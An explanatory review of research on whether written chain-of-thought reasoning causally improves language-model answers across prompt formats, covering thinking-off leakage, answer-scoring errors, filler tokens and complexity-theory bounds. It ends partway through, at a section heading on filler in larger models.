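# Does written reasoning improve language models' answers across prompt formats, and how can this be tested causally?

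## What does it mean for reasoning text to improve an answer?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer in small pieces, each of which depends on all the text before it. Many models get more questions right when they write out intermediate steps first, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes after reading a question and before giving its final answer. A direct answer is one with no reasoning trace before it. The gain is accuracy with a reasoning trace minus accuracy with direct answers on the same questions, in percentage points.

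Gains from reasoning can be large. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teammates with different information must deal with a bomb, the model Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with reasoning off and 59.7% with unlimited reasoning. The cause of such a gain is much harder to establish than its size, and it affects whether the gain will persist under a different prompt.

### Tokens and passes

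The small pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To produce one token, the model runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers that come up from the layer below. The top of the stack yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks one. That is one pass. The new token joins the end of the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

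S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(0) is the user's input, S(k) is the text after k new tokens, M is one pass of the model (including the random choice of token) and ⊕ means "append".

Only tokens carry information from one forward pass to the next. In practice, models store some internal results to save time, but they could recompute all of these from the tokens. Each pass also does a limited amount of computation, because the model uses the same number of layers for hard and easy questions.

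Suppose a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. To answer directly, a model has to do both the subtraction and the addition in one pass through its layers. With a reasoning trace, it can write "3" in one pass, then read the 3 and add 6 in a later pass. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. That person can solve long problems, but only if the words they write are useful to them after the reset.

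### From prompts to thinking modes

The apple example comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced chain-of-thought prompting. At the time, people usually prompted a model by showing it a few questions with their answers and then asking a new one. Wei and colleagues added the steps to the sample answers. For a question about tennis balls, they replaced "The answer is 11" with a solution that worked through 2 cans of 3 balls and the sum 5 + 6 before giving 11. The model answered the apple question with 27 after the plain samples, but after the worked samples it wrote out the two steps and reached 9. Eight worked samples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the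 numbers adjusted during training). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with plain samples.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the samples and put "Let's think step by step" before the answer. Their method calls the model first to write the steps, then again with a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to get the result. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

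Developers then trained models to write out their reasoning instead of relying on prompts to elicit it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, which the company had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed) to write a long reasoning trace before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first version, R1-Zero, received rewards for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The reward did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer.

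Many later models have a thinking mode, a setting that switches the trace on or off or adjusts its length. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one. Qwen3's developers took a model that already reasoned at length and trained it further on two kinds of examples. The thinking examples came from the model's own answers, filtered for quality. The non-thinking examples were a separate, curated collection covering coding, mathematics, creative writing, translation and more, each with an empty thinking block. Inserting an empty block makes the trained model answer directly. Switching thinking off therefore removes the trace and also selects behaviour that the model learned from different data.

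Most of the strongest commercial models no longer let users turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a request to disable thinking on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error. OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6.2 Astra that set reasoning effort to "none", and Google's *Gemini thinking* lists only low, medium and high settings for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some smaller models can still answer directly, including GPT-6.1 Terra, for which OpenAI accepts "none". All three companies also withhold the raw reasoning trace and show a summary at most. Outside researchers therefore cannot reliably get answers without reasoning from the leading models, or edit their traces. Causal experiments have to rely on smaller models and on open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

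### Four possible causes of a gain

The apple question is enough to illustrate all four.

Reasoning text may improve an answer through the content of its steps. For example, once "23 − 20 = 3" is written, the model only has to add 6 to a number it can read. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, call this the semantic-trace hypothesis. Wei and colleagues tested whether an equation alone is enough by prompting for one before the answer. This helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K. They concluded that GSM8K questions were too hard to turn into an equation without some reasoning in words.

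Extra computation alone may be enough to improve an answer, since the model runs another forward pass for every token before the answer, whatever the token is. If so, a row of dots before "9" would help as much as the subtraction does. Such dots are called filler tokens because they carry no information about the problem. Wang and Reid call this account the forward-pass-computation hypothesis. In an early test, Wei and colleagues had two models write as many dots as the needed equation had characters, and accuracy was about the same as without the dots. This result counts against the hypothesis for off-the-shelf models of 2022, which had not been trained to use dots.

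The prompt format may change how the model behaves. Prompt format means everything about a prompt except the problem itself: the wording, layout, number of worked examples, position of the answer and required output structure. For example, the phrase "step by step" may lead the model to write in the style of a careful textbook solution, while a bare question may lead it to answer in the style of a quick quiz.

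Prompt wording affects accuracy. Kojima and colleagues got 78.7% on MultiArith with "Let's think step by step", 57.5% with "Let's think" and 13.1% with "It's a beautiful day". But the different wordings also led to different traces, so these figures don't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the reasoning text. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that take images and video, gives a cleaner comparison. Some of its models have a thinking prompt that differs from the ordinary one by a single line or flag. With that prompt and an empty thought, they were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate than with thinking off, although they wrote no reasoning tokens in either case. Both are direct answers, but the measured gain from reasoning would be 2.0 to 6.4 points larger with the empty thought as the baseline than with thinking off.

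Behaviour can also change in cruder ways. When *Sanzaru* allowed Qwen-3.8-Flash up to 4,096 tokens of thinking, success rose from 20.4% to 30.6%. Over the 216 episodes, more teams acted, so timeouts fell from 75 to 41, but wrong actions also rose from 97 to 109.

Finally, answer extraction or scoring may create an apparent gain even when the answers are no better. For example, a scoring program that looks for the digit 9 fails the direct answer "nine apples" but passes a trace ending in "The answer is 9". Such errors can also make reasoning look worse than it is. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), with output capped at 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 87.5% on GSM8K without thinking and 18.0% with it. The cap had cut off 98.6% of the thinking responses, most of them presumably before they reached an answer. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the two modes were level.

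### Writing the gain down

Fix a model, a set of questions and a scoring rule. Let t be the trace condition, either "reasoning" or "direct", and let f be the prompt format. Then A(t, f) is the share of questions the model gets right under condition t in format f, and

gain in format f = A(reasoning, f) − A(direct, f)

As the notation shows, a gain is always measured in a particular format. Kojima and colleagues ran the same tasks with two cues for the final answer and kept everything else the same. One cue suited the type of answer, for example by asking for arabic numerals, and the other was always "The answer is". The table gives accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points.

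| Task | Cue | A(direct, f) | A(reasoning, f) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | Suited to answer type | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 |
| | "The answer is" | 22.7 | 79.3 | +56.6 |
| Coin Flip (is the coin still heads up?) | Suited to answer type | 12.8 | 91.4 | +78.6 |
| | "The answer is" | 53.8 | 87.8 | +34.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions on general knowledge) | Suited to answer type | 12.7 | 54.8 | +42.1 |
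| | "The answer is" | 54.3 | 52.3 | −2.0 |

The change barely affects the gain on MultiArith. On StrategyQA, a gain of 42.1 points disappears, almost entirely because the direct-answer score rises. Guessing would get roughly half of a set of yes-or-no questions right, so the original direct-answer score of 12.7% probably means that many direct answers weren't a usable yes or no. On Coin Flip, part of the gain seems to come from the cue, but a good part remains after the change.

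### Why observation is not enough

Checking whether longer traces end in better answers cannot replace an experiment, because models write longer traces and give more wrong answers on harder questions. Length and error can therefore be correlated even if length has no effect on accuracy. When Wang and Reid sampled traces from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in thinking mode, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. When they paired long and short traces that the model had written for the same question with the same approach, the correlation shrank to about zero.

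The positive correlation between accuracy and trace length in R1-Zero's training curves also calls for caution. Training was changing the whole model while both rose, and the improved model might have done better with short traces as well.

An experimenter can test whether reasoning improves answers by intervening, which means changing the trace or the prompt while holding everything else fixed. Asking every question with and without a reasoning trace is an intervention on t, the variable for whether a trace is present. Because each question is compared with itself, differences in difficulty between questions don't bias the result. But the experimenter must control t. Anthropic's current models can skip thinking on a simple request, so if a researcher grouped their answers by whether a trace appeared, the group without traces would contain a larger share of easy questions.

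A well-run comparison of A(reasoning, f) with A(direct, f) can show that switching from direct answering to reasoning matters, but not why. The switch changes several things at once: the written content, the number of forward passes, often the prompt, and sometimes the form of the final answer. Separating these causes requires narrower changes. Replacing the reasoning with an equal number of filler tokens removes the content but keeps the number of passes the same. Regrading the answers by hand leaves the model's output unchanged and tests only the scoring.

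### Two senses of transfer

Full transfer between prompt formats requires both the gain from reasoning and its cause to transfer. The gain transfers if A(reasoning, f) − A(direct, f) is about the same in both formats. The cause transfers if the same mechanism produces the gain in both, so that an intervention that removes the gain in one format also removes it in the other.

In an invented example, a model answers the same 100 word problems in two prompt formats. In each format, it scores 60% when it answers directly and 70% with a reasoning trace.

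Format 1 opens with solved examples and requires the answer as digits in a labelled field. Thanks to the examples, the model gets 70 problems right without writing any steps. But it writes ten of those answers as words, such as "twenty-four", and the scoring program rejects them. With a reasoning trace, the model gets the same 70 problems right and writes all the answers in digits.

Format 2 has no solved examples, and its scoring program reads every answer correctly. When the model answers directly, it gets 60 problems right. It misses ten others because each needs a subtotal that isn't in the prompt, which the reasoning trace supplies.

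| Invented scores, in percent | Format 1 | Format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, as scored | 70 | 70 |
| Direct, as scored | 60 | 60 |
| Direct, regraded by hand | 70 | 60 |
| Direct, with the subtotal supplied, as scored | 60 | 70 |

Regrading removes the gain in Format 1 but not in Format 2, while supplying the subtotal removes it in Format 2 but not in Format 1. The 10-point gain therefore has a different cause in each format, which matters for predicting the gain in a third. If the third format keeps the solved examples and uses the better scoring program, the expected gain is zero, even though both earlier formats showed a 10-point gain.

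The same cause can also operate in another format without producing a measured gain. In a fourth format, the steps might supply missing subtotals just as they do in Format 2, but a tight output limit might cut off so many traces that the measured gain is zero or negative.

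## Is the measured gain in the answers or in the way they are compared and scored?

A measured gain can mislead in two ways. The supposedly direct answers may contain some reasoning, so the experiment compares more reasoning with less. Or the scoring program may reject more correct answers in one condition than the other.

### Switching thinking off

An experimenter can get direct answers by switching thinking off, inserting an empty thinking block, telling the model not to reason, or writing the start of its reply, such as "The answer is".

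Since Qwen3's off switch inserts an empty block, these two methods share the weakness that the model can reason in its visible reply instead. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a judge model read replies from three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking off, and it found reasoning in 92–100% of them. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B's replies averaged 958 tokens and included words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times in all. An older Qwen model without a thinking mode never used these words. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off setting of such models as "a softened form of thinking".

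Leakage of this kind can hide most of a gain. Wang and colleagues trained one base model in three ways: on long reasoning traces only, on short solutions only, and on a mixture of both, with a switch to turn thinking on or off. On MATH500, the trace-only model beat the short-solution model by 33.6 points (86.7% against 53.1%). The mixed model gained only 8.7 points when thinking was switched on, because it already scored 77.4% with thinking off. Its replies with thinking off averaged 2,971 tokens, against 430 for the short-solution model. Even 430 tokens leave room for a worked solution, so neither baseline consists strictly of direct answers.

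Further training can increase the leakage. Developers sometimes take a model that can answer with thinking on or off and train it with thinking off to improve its quick answers. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested where the improvement comes from. They averaged the original model's internal activity in each mode and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Pushing the original model along this direction with thinking off, without retraining it, produced 92–110% of the best trained version's gain in accuracy on competition mathematics. In nine improved versions, cancelling the shift along this direction removed 42–79% of the improvement, while pushing in a random direction changed almost nothing. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) also attributes a large part of such improvements to leaked thinking, based on interventions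 on weights and attention heads. The measured gain from reasoning could therefore shrink after this training largely because the "direct" answers now contain more reasoning.

### How much reasoning survives stronger suppression

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, compared suppression methods on yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended mathematics, with two benchmarks for each. They tested three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash in six settings. Two settings encouraged reasoning: thinking on, and thinking off with the instruction "Think step by step". The other four discouraged it:

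- thinking off, with no further instruction
- thinking off, with permission for a very short lead-in but no explanation
- thinking off, with the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning"
- thinking off, with a reply that already began "The answer is" and an open answer box for the model to complete

Gemini's lowest setting reduces thinking but does not fully disable it. Lei and colleagues prefilled the reply only for the Qwen models and DeepSeek, because they could not confirm that the other two services let a user start the model's reply. Putting the same opening words in the user's message did not work as a substitute, because the models then behaved much as they did with thinking off and no further instruction.

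A judge model classified whether the text before each answer contained a step of inference, such as a calculation or an elimination, using only that text and the question. Restating the question did not count. Five people labelled 600 replies and agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time on average. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained inference.

| Answer type | Thinking off | Thinking off, strict instruction |
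|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7 | 62.0 |

On open-ended mathematics, switching thinking off removed the thinking block but almost none of the visible reasoning. Most replies still contained reasoning even under the strict instruction.

The subject matter explains only part of this pattern. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions whose answers were numbers, rewrote them in other formats, and gave them to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. When the questions were in their original form, 87.0% of the replies contained inference. When the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, that share fell to 36.9%, but accuracy barely changed. When the question offered no options, the share was 90.1%, and accuracy fell from 77.8% to 52.6%.

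Suppression also lowered accuracy more as the range of possible answers widened. Across the five models with a true off setting, the strict instruction lowered accuracy on open-ended mathematics by about 15 points. The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, for the four models that also received the prefilled reply.

| Answer type | Thinking off | Strict instruction | Prefilled reply |
|---|---|---|---|
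| Yes or no | 83.9 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| Multiple choice | 77.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 |
| Open-ended mathematics | 83.8 | 71.6 | 32.8 |

The prefilled reply probably comes closest to a direct answer, but lost reasoning explains only part of its 51-point drop on open-ended mathematics. The runs used fewer questions for some models and a different version of DeepSeek. DeepSeek also left the answer box empty, unclosed or unreadable in 32.6% of its replies, which Lei and colleagues marked wrong. One reply skipped the box and continued "no, because Hawaii is a U.S. state, not a territory". Some replies still included reasoning. A Qwen model filled its box with "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160", and another reply answered "yes", worked through the problem and corrected itself to "no". Lei and colleagues scored only the first box, which is right for a direct-answer condition because it stops later reasoning from improving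 the score.

Models also differ in how well they follow the strict instruction to give only the answer, and this can look like a difference in how much they benefit from reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B never followed the instruction, and it scored 90.0%. Qwen3-32B followed it in 93.2% of its replies, and its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 44.4%. With thinking on, the models scored 87.0% and 93.1%. An experimenter who assumed that both models had followed the instruction would report that reasoning lowers the smaller model's accuracy by 3.0 points and raises the larger one's by 48.7. Compared with the plain thinking-off setting, both models score slightly lower with thinking on.

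### Asking for an explanation after the answer

Wording can change accuracy even when the answer comes first. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, told models with thinking off to "State the final answer immediately", then tested the same instruction with "and justify your answer" added. The justification came after the answer, so its text could not have affected the answer, but the request still raised accuracy in 99 of 117 model-benchmark combinations. Llama-3.3-70B went from 19.8% to 28.7% on AMC 8, an American school mathematics competition. On GSM8K, most changes were under two percentage points and several were negative.

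The median reply reached its answer within about 11 tokens in both conditions, so hidden reasoning is an unlikely explanation. Answer extraction can't explain much either, because Sin and colleagues recovered the answer from at least 99.6% of replies in every combination.

They also tried other follow-up requests on three models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average accuracy was 35.9% when the prompt requested a justification, 34.5% for a confidence statement, 32.6% for a summary and 33.7% with no request. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy was higher with each of the three requests than with none, so part of the effect there may come from requesting more text of any kind. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model prepares for later tokens while it computes the current one, so an upcoming justification shapes the answer. The accuracy figures fit that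 explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the word "justify" elicits more careful behaviour.

Either way, the control prompt needs to include the same request as the reasoning prompt. Prompts that elicit reasoning often ask for an explanation, while prompts for direct answers rarely do. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, show how much this mismatch can matter.

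| Accuracy, in percent | Thinking off | Low-effort thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9 | 85.4 | +24.5 |
| Answer, then justify | 70.6 | 93.8 | +23.2 |

With matched prompts, the gain is about 24 points. Comparing the top-left score with the bottom-right one would give 32.9.

An instruction to answer at once can also stop a model from reasoning in the condition where it is supposed to reason. With thinking turned on and an answer-only prompt, Qwen3-8B left its thinking block empty on 78% of the AMC 8 problems and scored 23.5%. It scored 91.8% when the prompt asked for a justification. Experimenters therefore need to check for reasoning traces in both conditions.

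### Unparsed answers

Most benchmarks score a reply with a program that looks for a pattern such as "Final answer:" and compares what follows with an answer key. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how often such programs mis-score replies. They gave 36 open-weight models 15 tasks and told them to end each reply with that phrase and their answer. They compared the program's scores with those of a larger language model, whose judgments matched 97.5% of 3,212 human judgments.

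The program agreed with the larger model on 88.8% of multiple-choice replies, 87.3% of mathematics replies and 73.0% of replies to questions about a passage. Some models lost far more than others. Llama-3-70B lost 30.4 points on mathematics, 29.0 of them because the program found no answer to extract. Qwen3-32B lost 23.8 points on multiple choice, almost all because the program extracted an answer but failed to match it to the key, while Gemma-3-27B lost none on the same tasks.

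Errors of this size exceed many reported gains, but they distort a gain only if they differ between conditions. Let e(t) be the share of questions on which the program wrongly rejects an answer under condition t, minus the share on which it wrongly accepts one. Then

measured gain = true gain + e(direct) − e(reasoning)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in each condition. The scoring program marks every answer it cannot parse as wrong, and a person then reads those answers. All figures here are invented.

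| | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as right | 600 | 700 |
| Unparsed | 80 | 10 |
| Unparsed but right | 60 | 5 |
| Right after the check | 660 | 705 |

The program reports 60.0% for direct answers and 70.0% for answers with reasoning, a gain of 10 points. After the check, the scores are 66.0% and 70.5%, so the gain is 4.5 points. The other 5.5 points came from the program's failure to read some direct answers, because e(direct) was 6.0 points and e(reasoning) was only 0.5.

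Excluding unparsed answers would not solve the problem, because they were not typical of the rest. The scores would become 600 out of 920 and 700 out of 990, a gain of 5.5 points. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes unparsed answers after a manual check of 500 replies, in which its parser extracted 98.7% of the answers. The parser failed on replies with contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, or endless repetition. The last two seem especially likely in long traces, so excluding such replies could overstate accuracy in the reasoning condition.

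Requiring an output structure such as JSON, or adding filler that makes a model stop using its answer format, can also increase the number of unparsed answers in only one condition.

### Other scoring errors

A better extractor cannot fix truncation, because the model never wrote the missing answer. Lei and colleagues capped the two smaller Qwen3 models at 4,096 tokens with thinking on. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B scored 55.3% with thinking on and 69.1% with it off. The cap may explain much of the lower score with thinking on, but Lei and colleagues do not report how many of these traces reached it. Rerunning the truncated questions with a higher cap would show how much the original cap had lowered accuracy.

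Answer keys contain errors too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found mistakes in German translations of school word problems that changed the correct answer, so a model that solved the translated problem would not match the key. The same study found that a widely available scoring script treats every full stop as a decimal point, so it could read the German "1.000" (one thousand) as 1. If 3% of the keys are wrong and neither condition matches them, a true gain of 10 points would be measured as about 9.7. The distortion is larger if a wrong key matches the mistake a model makes when it answers quickly.

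Lucky guesses usually shrink a gain on multiple-choice questions. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random from m options, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/m

Raising k by 20 points therefore raises the score by 15 points with four options and by only 10 with two.

A scoring program can also mark a response correct by chance. According to *ABCD* (2026), when MMLU-Pro's usual patterns fail to find an answer, its program accepts a stray capital letter from A to J. The pronoun "I" would qualify, so a long trace with no conclusion might still be marked correct. *ABCD* instead searches for the full text of an option. If the model gave no answer, it picks an option at random, so a missing answer has the same chance of being marked correct in both conditions.

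Repeating the questions with the options in a different order reveals some of the guessing. When Lei and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B this way with thinking turned off, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, but the model chose the same option on just 82.5% of questions.

Contaminated questions are ones that the model saw during training, often with their answers. A model may recall such an answer without reasoning, which raises the direct score and shrinks the gain. Lei and colleagues mention a test for contamination that suppresses reasoning and checks for signs that the model has memorised the answers. A correct answer without reasoning is weak evidence of contamination by itself, since the question may be easy. New questions, or old ones with changed numbers, give a better comparison.

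### Checking the answers independently

A second extractor, built separately from the first, can catch answers the first one missed. It should receive no information about which condition a reply came from. A long trace reveals the condition even when the label is hidden, so the experimenter should pass on only the text after the trace. Language models can do this job well if they are large enough. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model marked 98.6% of answers correctly. The 0.6-billion-parameter version marked only 50.2% correctly, compared with 88.1% for the pattern-matching program.

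An extractor that is right 95% of the time can still distort a small gain. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), human checks put the accuracy of a model-based extractor at 95–99%, depending on the task. The study then corrected its scores with prediction-powered inference, a method that uses a small human-checked sample to estimate the error of the automatic marks. For an accuracy score, the basic version is

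corrected score = automatic score on all questions + average of (human mark − automatic mark) on the sample

In the invented example, people checking a random sample of direct answers would on average accept 6 percentage points more of them than the program did, raising the score from 60% to 66%. The reasoning condition needs its own sample because the program's error rate is different there.

For mathematics, a symbolic checker tests whether two expressions have the same value, so 1/2 matches 0.5 and x(x + 1) matches x² + x. The choice of comparison can affect the measured gain. On open-ended numerical questions, Lei and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B scored 49.0% with thinking off and 41.6% with thinking on when they compared the text of the answers. When they compared values, the scores were 52.6% and 43.9%. Thinking therefore lowered the score by 7.4 points by text and 8.7 by value.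 Symbolic checking doesn't help if the extractor has missed the answer. On MATH, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues combined pattern matching with a symbolic tool called Math-Verify and still judged only 73.3% of replies correctly.

Substituting an answer into the problem checks it without relying on the answer key. One question in *Thinking Inertia* asks for the area of a rectangle whose length is twice its width and whose diagonal is 5√5. An area of 50 implies sides of 5 and 10, and 5² + 10² = 125 = (5√5)², so 50 is correct even if the key differs. The check has to cover every condition in the question. Another problem includes the word "smallest". Qwen3-4B correctly answered −9 with thinking off, but under the strict instruction it gave 9, which does not meet that condition. A check that ignored the word might accept both answers.

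For programming tasks, the experimenter can run the model's code on inputs with known outputs. This accepts any working solution, however it is written, but it can also pass a program that fails on other inputs. For proofs, a checker such as Lean verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

Human readers can then concentrate on the replies where two scoring methods disagree. They also need to read a random sample of the agreements, since both methods may make the same mistake. *LogicSkills* (2026) used a version of this audit on 100 extracted answers. A language model flagged five as doubtful, and a person reviewed those five and ten of the others. The person found one clear error and one ambiguous case, which the study reports as 98–99% accuracy. That figure counts the 85 answers that no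 person read as correct. In the clear error, the model changed its answer partway through the reply and the extractor kept the earlier one. A model has more opportunities to change its answer in a long reasoning trace, so an audit should sample each condition separately.

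## Do extra tokens help when they say nothing about the problem?

With a true direct-answer baseline and reliable scoring, an experimenter can start to look for the cause of a gain. To test whether the extra passes are enough on their own, the experimenter replaces the reasoning trace with filler tokens and compares three accuracies:

share of the gain that filler recovers = (A(filler, f) − A(direct, f)) / (A(reasoning, f) − A(direct, f))

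A share near 1 would mean that the content of the reasoning hardly matters, while a share near 0 would mean that extra tokens don't help without it.

### Sequential depth and parallel room

Filler tokens and written steps add different kinds of computation. In a model with 60 layers, each layer works on the output of the layer below, at the current token and at earlier ones. Information can move up through the layers and on to later tokens, but it cannot move back down. Adding 100 dots after the question gives the model 100 more positions at which to compute, but a chain of calculations in which each needs the previous result still has to fit into 60 layers.

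A written step gets around this limit. In the apple example, the pass after the written "3" takes it in at the bottom layer, with all 60 layers still ahead. For a model with L layers and k tokens before the answer,

longest chain with filler = L

longest chain with written steps = (k + 1) × L

Written steps add sequential depth. Filler adds only parallel room, which is useful when a problem breaks up into parts that don't depend on each other. (Parallel work also takes less time, so supplied filler adds less waiting than tokens that the model writes.)

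Tracking a shuffle shows the difference. Five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and each move swaps the contents of two positions.

| Move | Row after the move |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 4 | D C E B A |

If a model writes out the right-hand column, it only has to apply one swap at a time to the previous row, which it can read. A thousand moves require a thousand rows, but later rows are no harder to produce than the first.

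A model that answers directly has to do all this inside its layers, and going through the moves in order would use more layers for each extra move. It can use fewer layers by combining moves before applying them. The first two moves together fill the row from old positions 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, and the last two fill it from old positions 4, 2, 5, 1, 3. Applying the second rearrangement to B C A D E gives D C E B A, the same result as before. The two combinations don't depend on each other, so the model can work them out at the same time in different places. Eight moves then need three rounds of combining, and 1,000 moves need ten, because each round halves the number of rearrangements left. Filler can supply more places for this work but not more rounds. If there is no better shortcut, a long enough list of moves will need more layers than any fixed number.

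### What the theorems establish

Complexity theory addresses whether a better shortcut exists. It sorts problems by the resources they need as the input gets longer. Four classes are relevant here, each contained in the next. "Polynomial" growth means growth like n² or n³, rather than 2ⁿ, where n is the input length.

- TC⁰: problems for circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, some of which report whether most of their inputs are on
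- NC¹: problems for circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows like log n
- L: problems for programs whose memory grows like log n
- P: problems for programs whose running time grows polynomially

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, placed written reasoning on this scale. They studied an idealised transformer, the design behind most language models. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve if it writes t(n) tokens before answering an input of length n. They proved that

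TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left side means that a transformer can simulate one step of an ordinary computer program (formally, a Turing machine) with each token it writes. The right side means that the transformer can't solve problems needing more memory than the number of written tokens plus a small allowance. A further bound limits it to problems that a program can solve in about t(n)² + n² steps. The table lists the consequences, and its last row covers filler tokens.

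| Tokens before the answer | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n written tokens | Nothing outside L |
| About n written tokens | At least everything a finite automaton can solve |
| Polynomially many written tokens | Exactly P |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Exactly TC⁰ |

A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The last row comes from separate work on "padding", which is what theorists call filler. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that such results hold across many variants of the architecture, as long as the model's numbers become more precise as the input grows. At constant precision, a model with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems outside AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates.

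A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each order of the five objects, can track the shuffle, so a model that writes out the rows can track a shuffle of any length. The problem is also as hard as any in NC¹, and five is the smallest number of objects for which that is true. A model that answers directly therefore cannot track shuffles of every length, with or without filler, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class.

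That last condition is an assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof of what a model can do with written steps doesn't depend on it, but the claim that a model can't do the same without those steps requires TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. AI systems have settled many open problems in complexity theory since October 2026, so this 2023 assumption could have been proved by now. However, it isn't among the results that Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) picked out from OpenAI's first 722 manuscripts, and the better-known P versus NP question was still open in early December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). It seems safest to keep treating TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as a conjecture.

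Even if the conjecture is true, we can't conclude much from the theorems about benchmark results. They concern inputs that grow without limit and the best possible weights, not the weights that training finds. If a round of combining took two layers, a 60-layer model would have room for 30 rounds, enough for a billion moves. A real model that fails on a shuffle of 20 moves is therefore more likely to have never learned the shortcut than to have run out of layers. Since the theorems don't set limits for short problems, filler might well help on those with several dependent steps, but only experiments can show whether it does.

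### The early verdict

Dots did not help the two models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022, in the first tests of filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes a similar result from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning of commercial models with dots.

Two groups then tried training models to use filler. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman got small transformers to use it, but only by training them on a narrow task with reasoning examples that split into parallel parts. In *Think Before You Speak* (2024), Goyal and colleagues added a pause token. Models trained with the token from the start did better on a range of benchmarks, but adding it only in fine-tuning, a later stage, gave mixed results. Filler seemed able to help in principle, but not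 in models without such training.

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, reported an exception. They gave ordinary models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters prompts with between 16 and 8,192 spaces, tabs, full stops or similar tokens inserted just before the cue "Answer:". On multiple-choice questions, the smallest model gained up to 12.4 points, and the larger ones gained much less. Past 1,024 tokens, accuracy almost always fell to between 20% and 30%, about the level of guessing among four options. Placing the filler after "Answer:" made results much worse, probably because the most likely token after a long run of dots is another dot.

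The 12.4-point gain is weak evidence that the model did useful extra work. It is the largest gain from many combinations of filler type and length. Jang and colleagues also took the most probable option letter as the model's answer, and small models often favour one letter regardless of the question. Filler that reduced this bias would raise the score without helping the model solve the problems.

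### Filler in larger models

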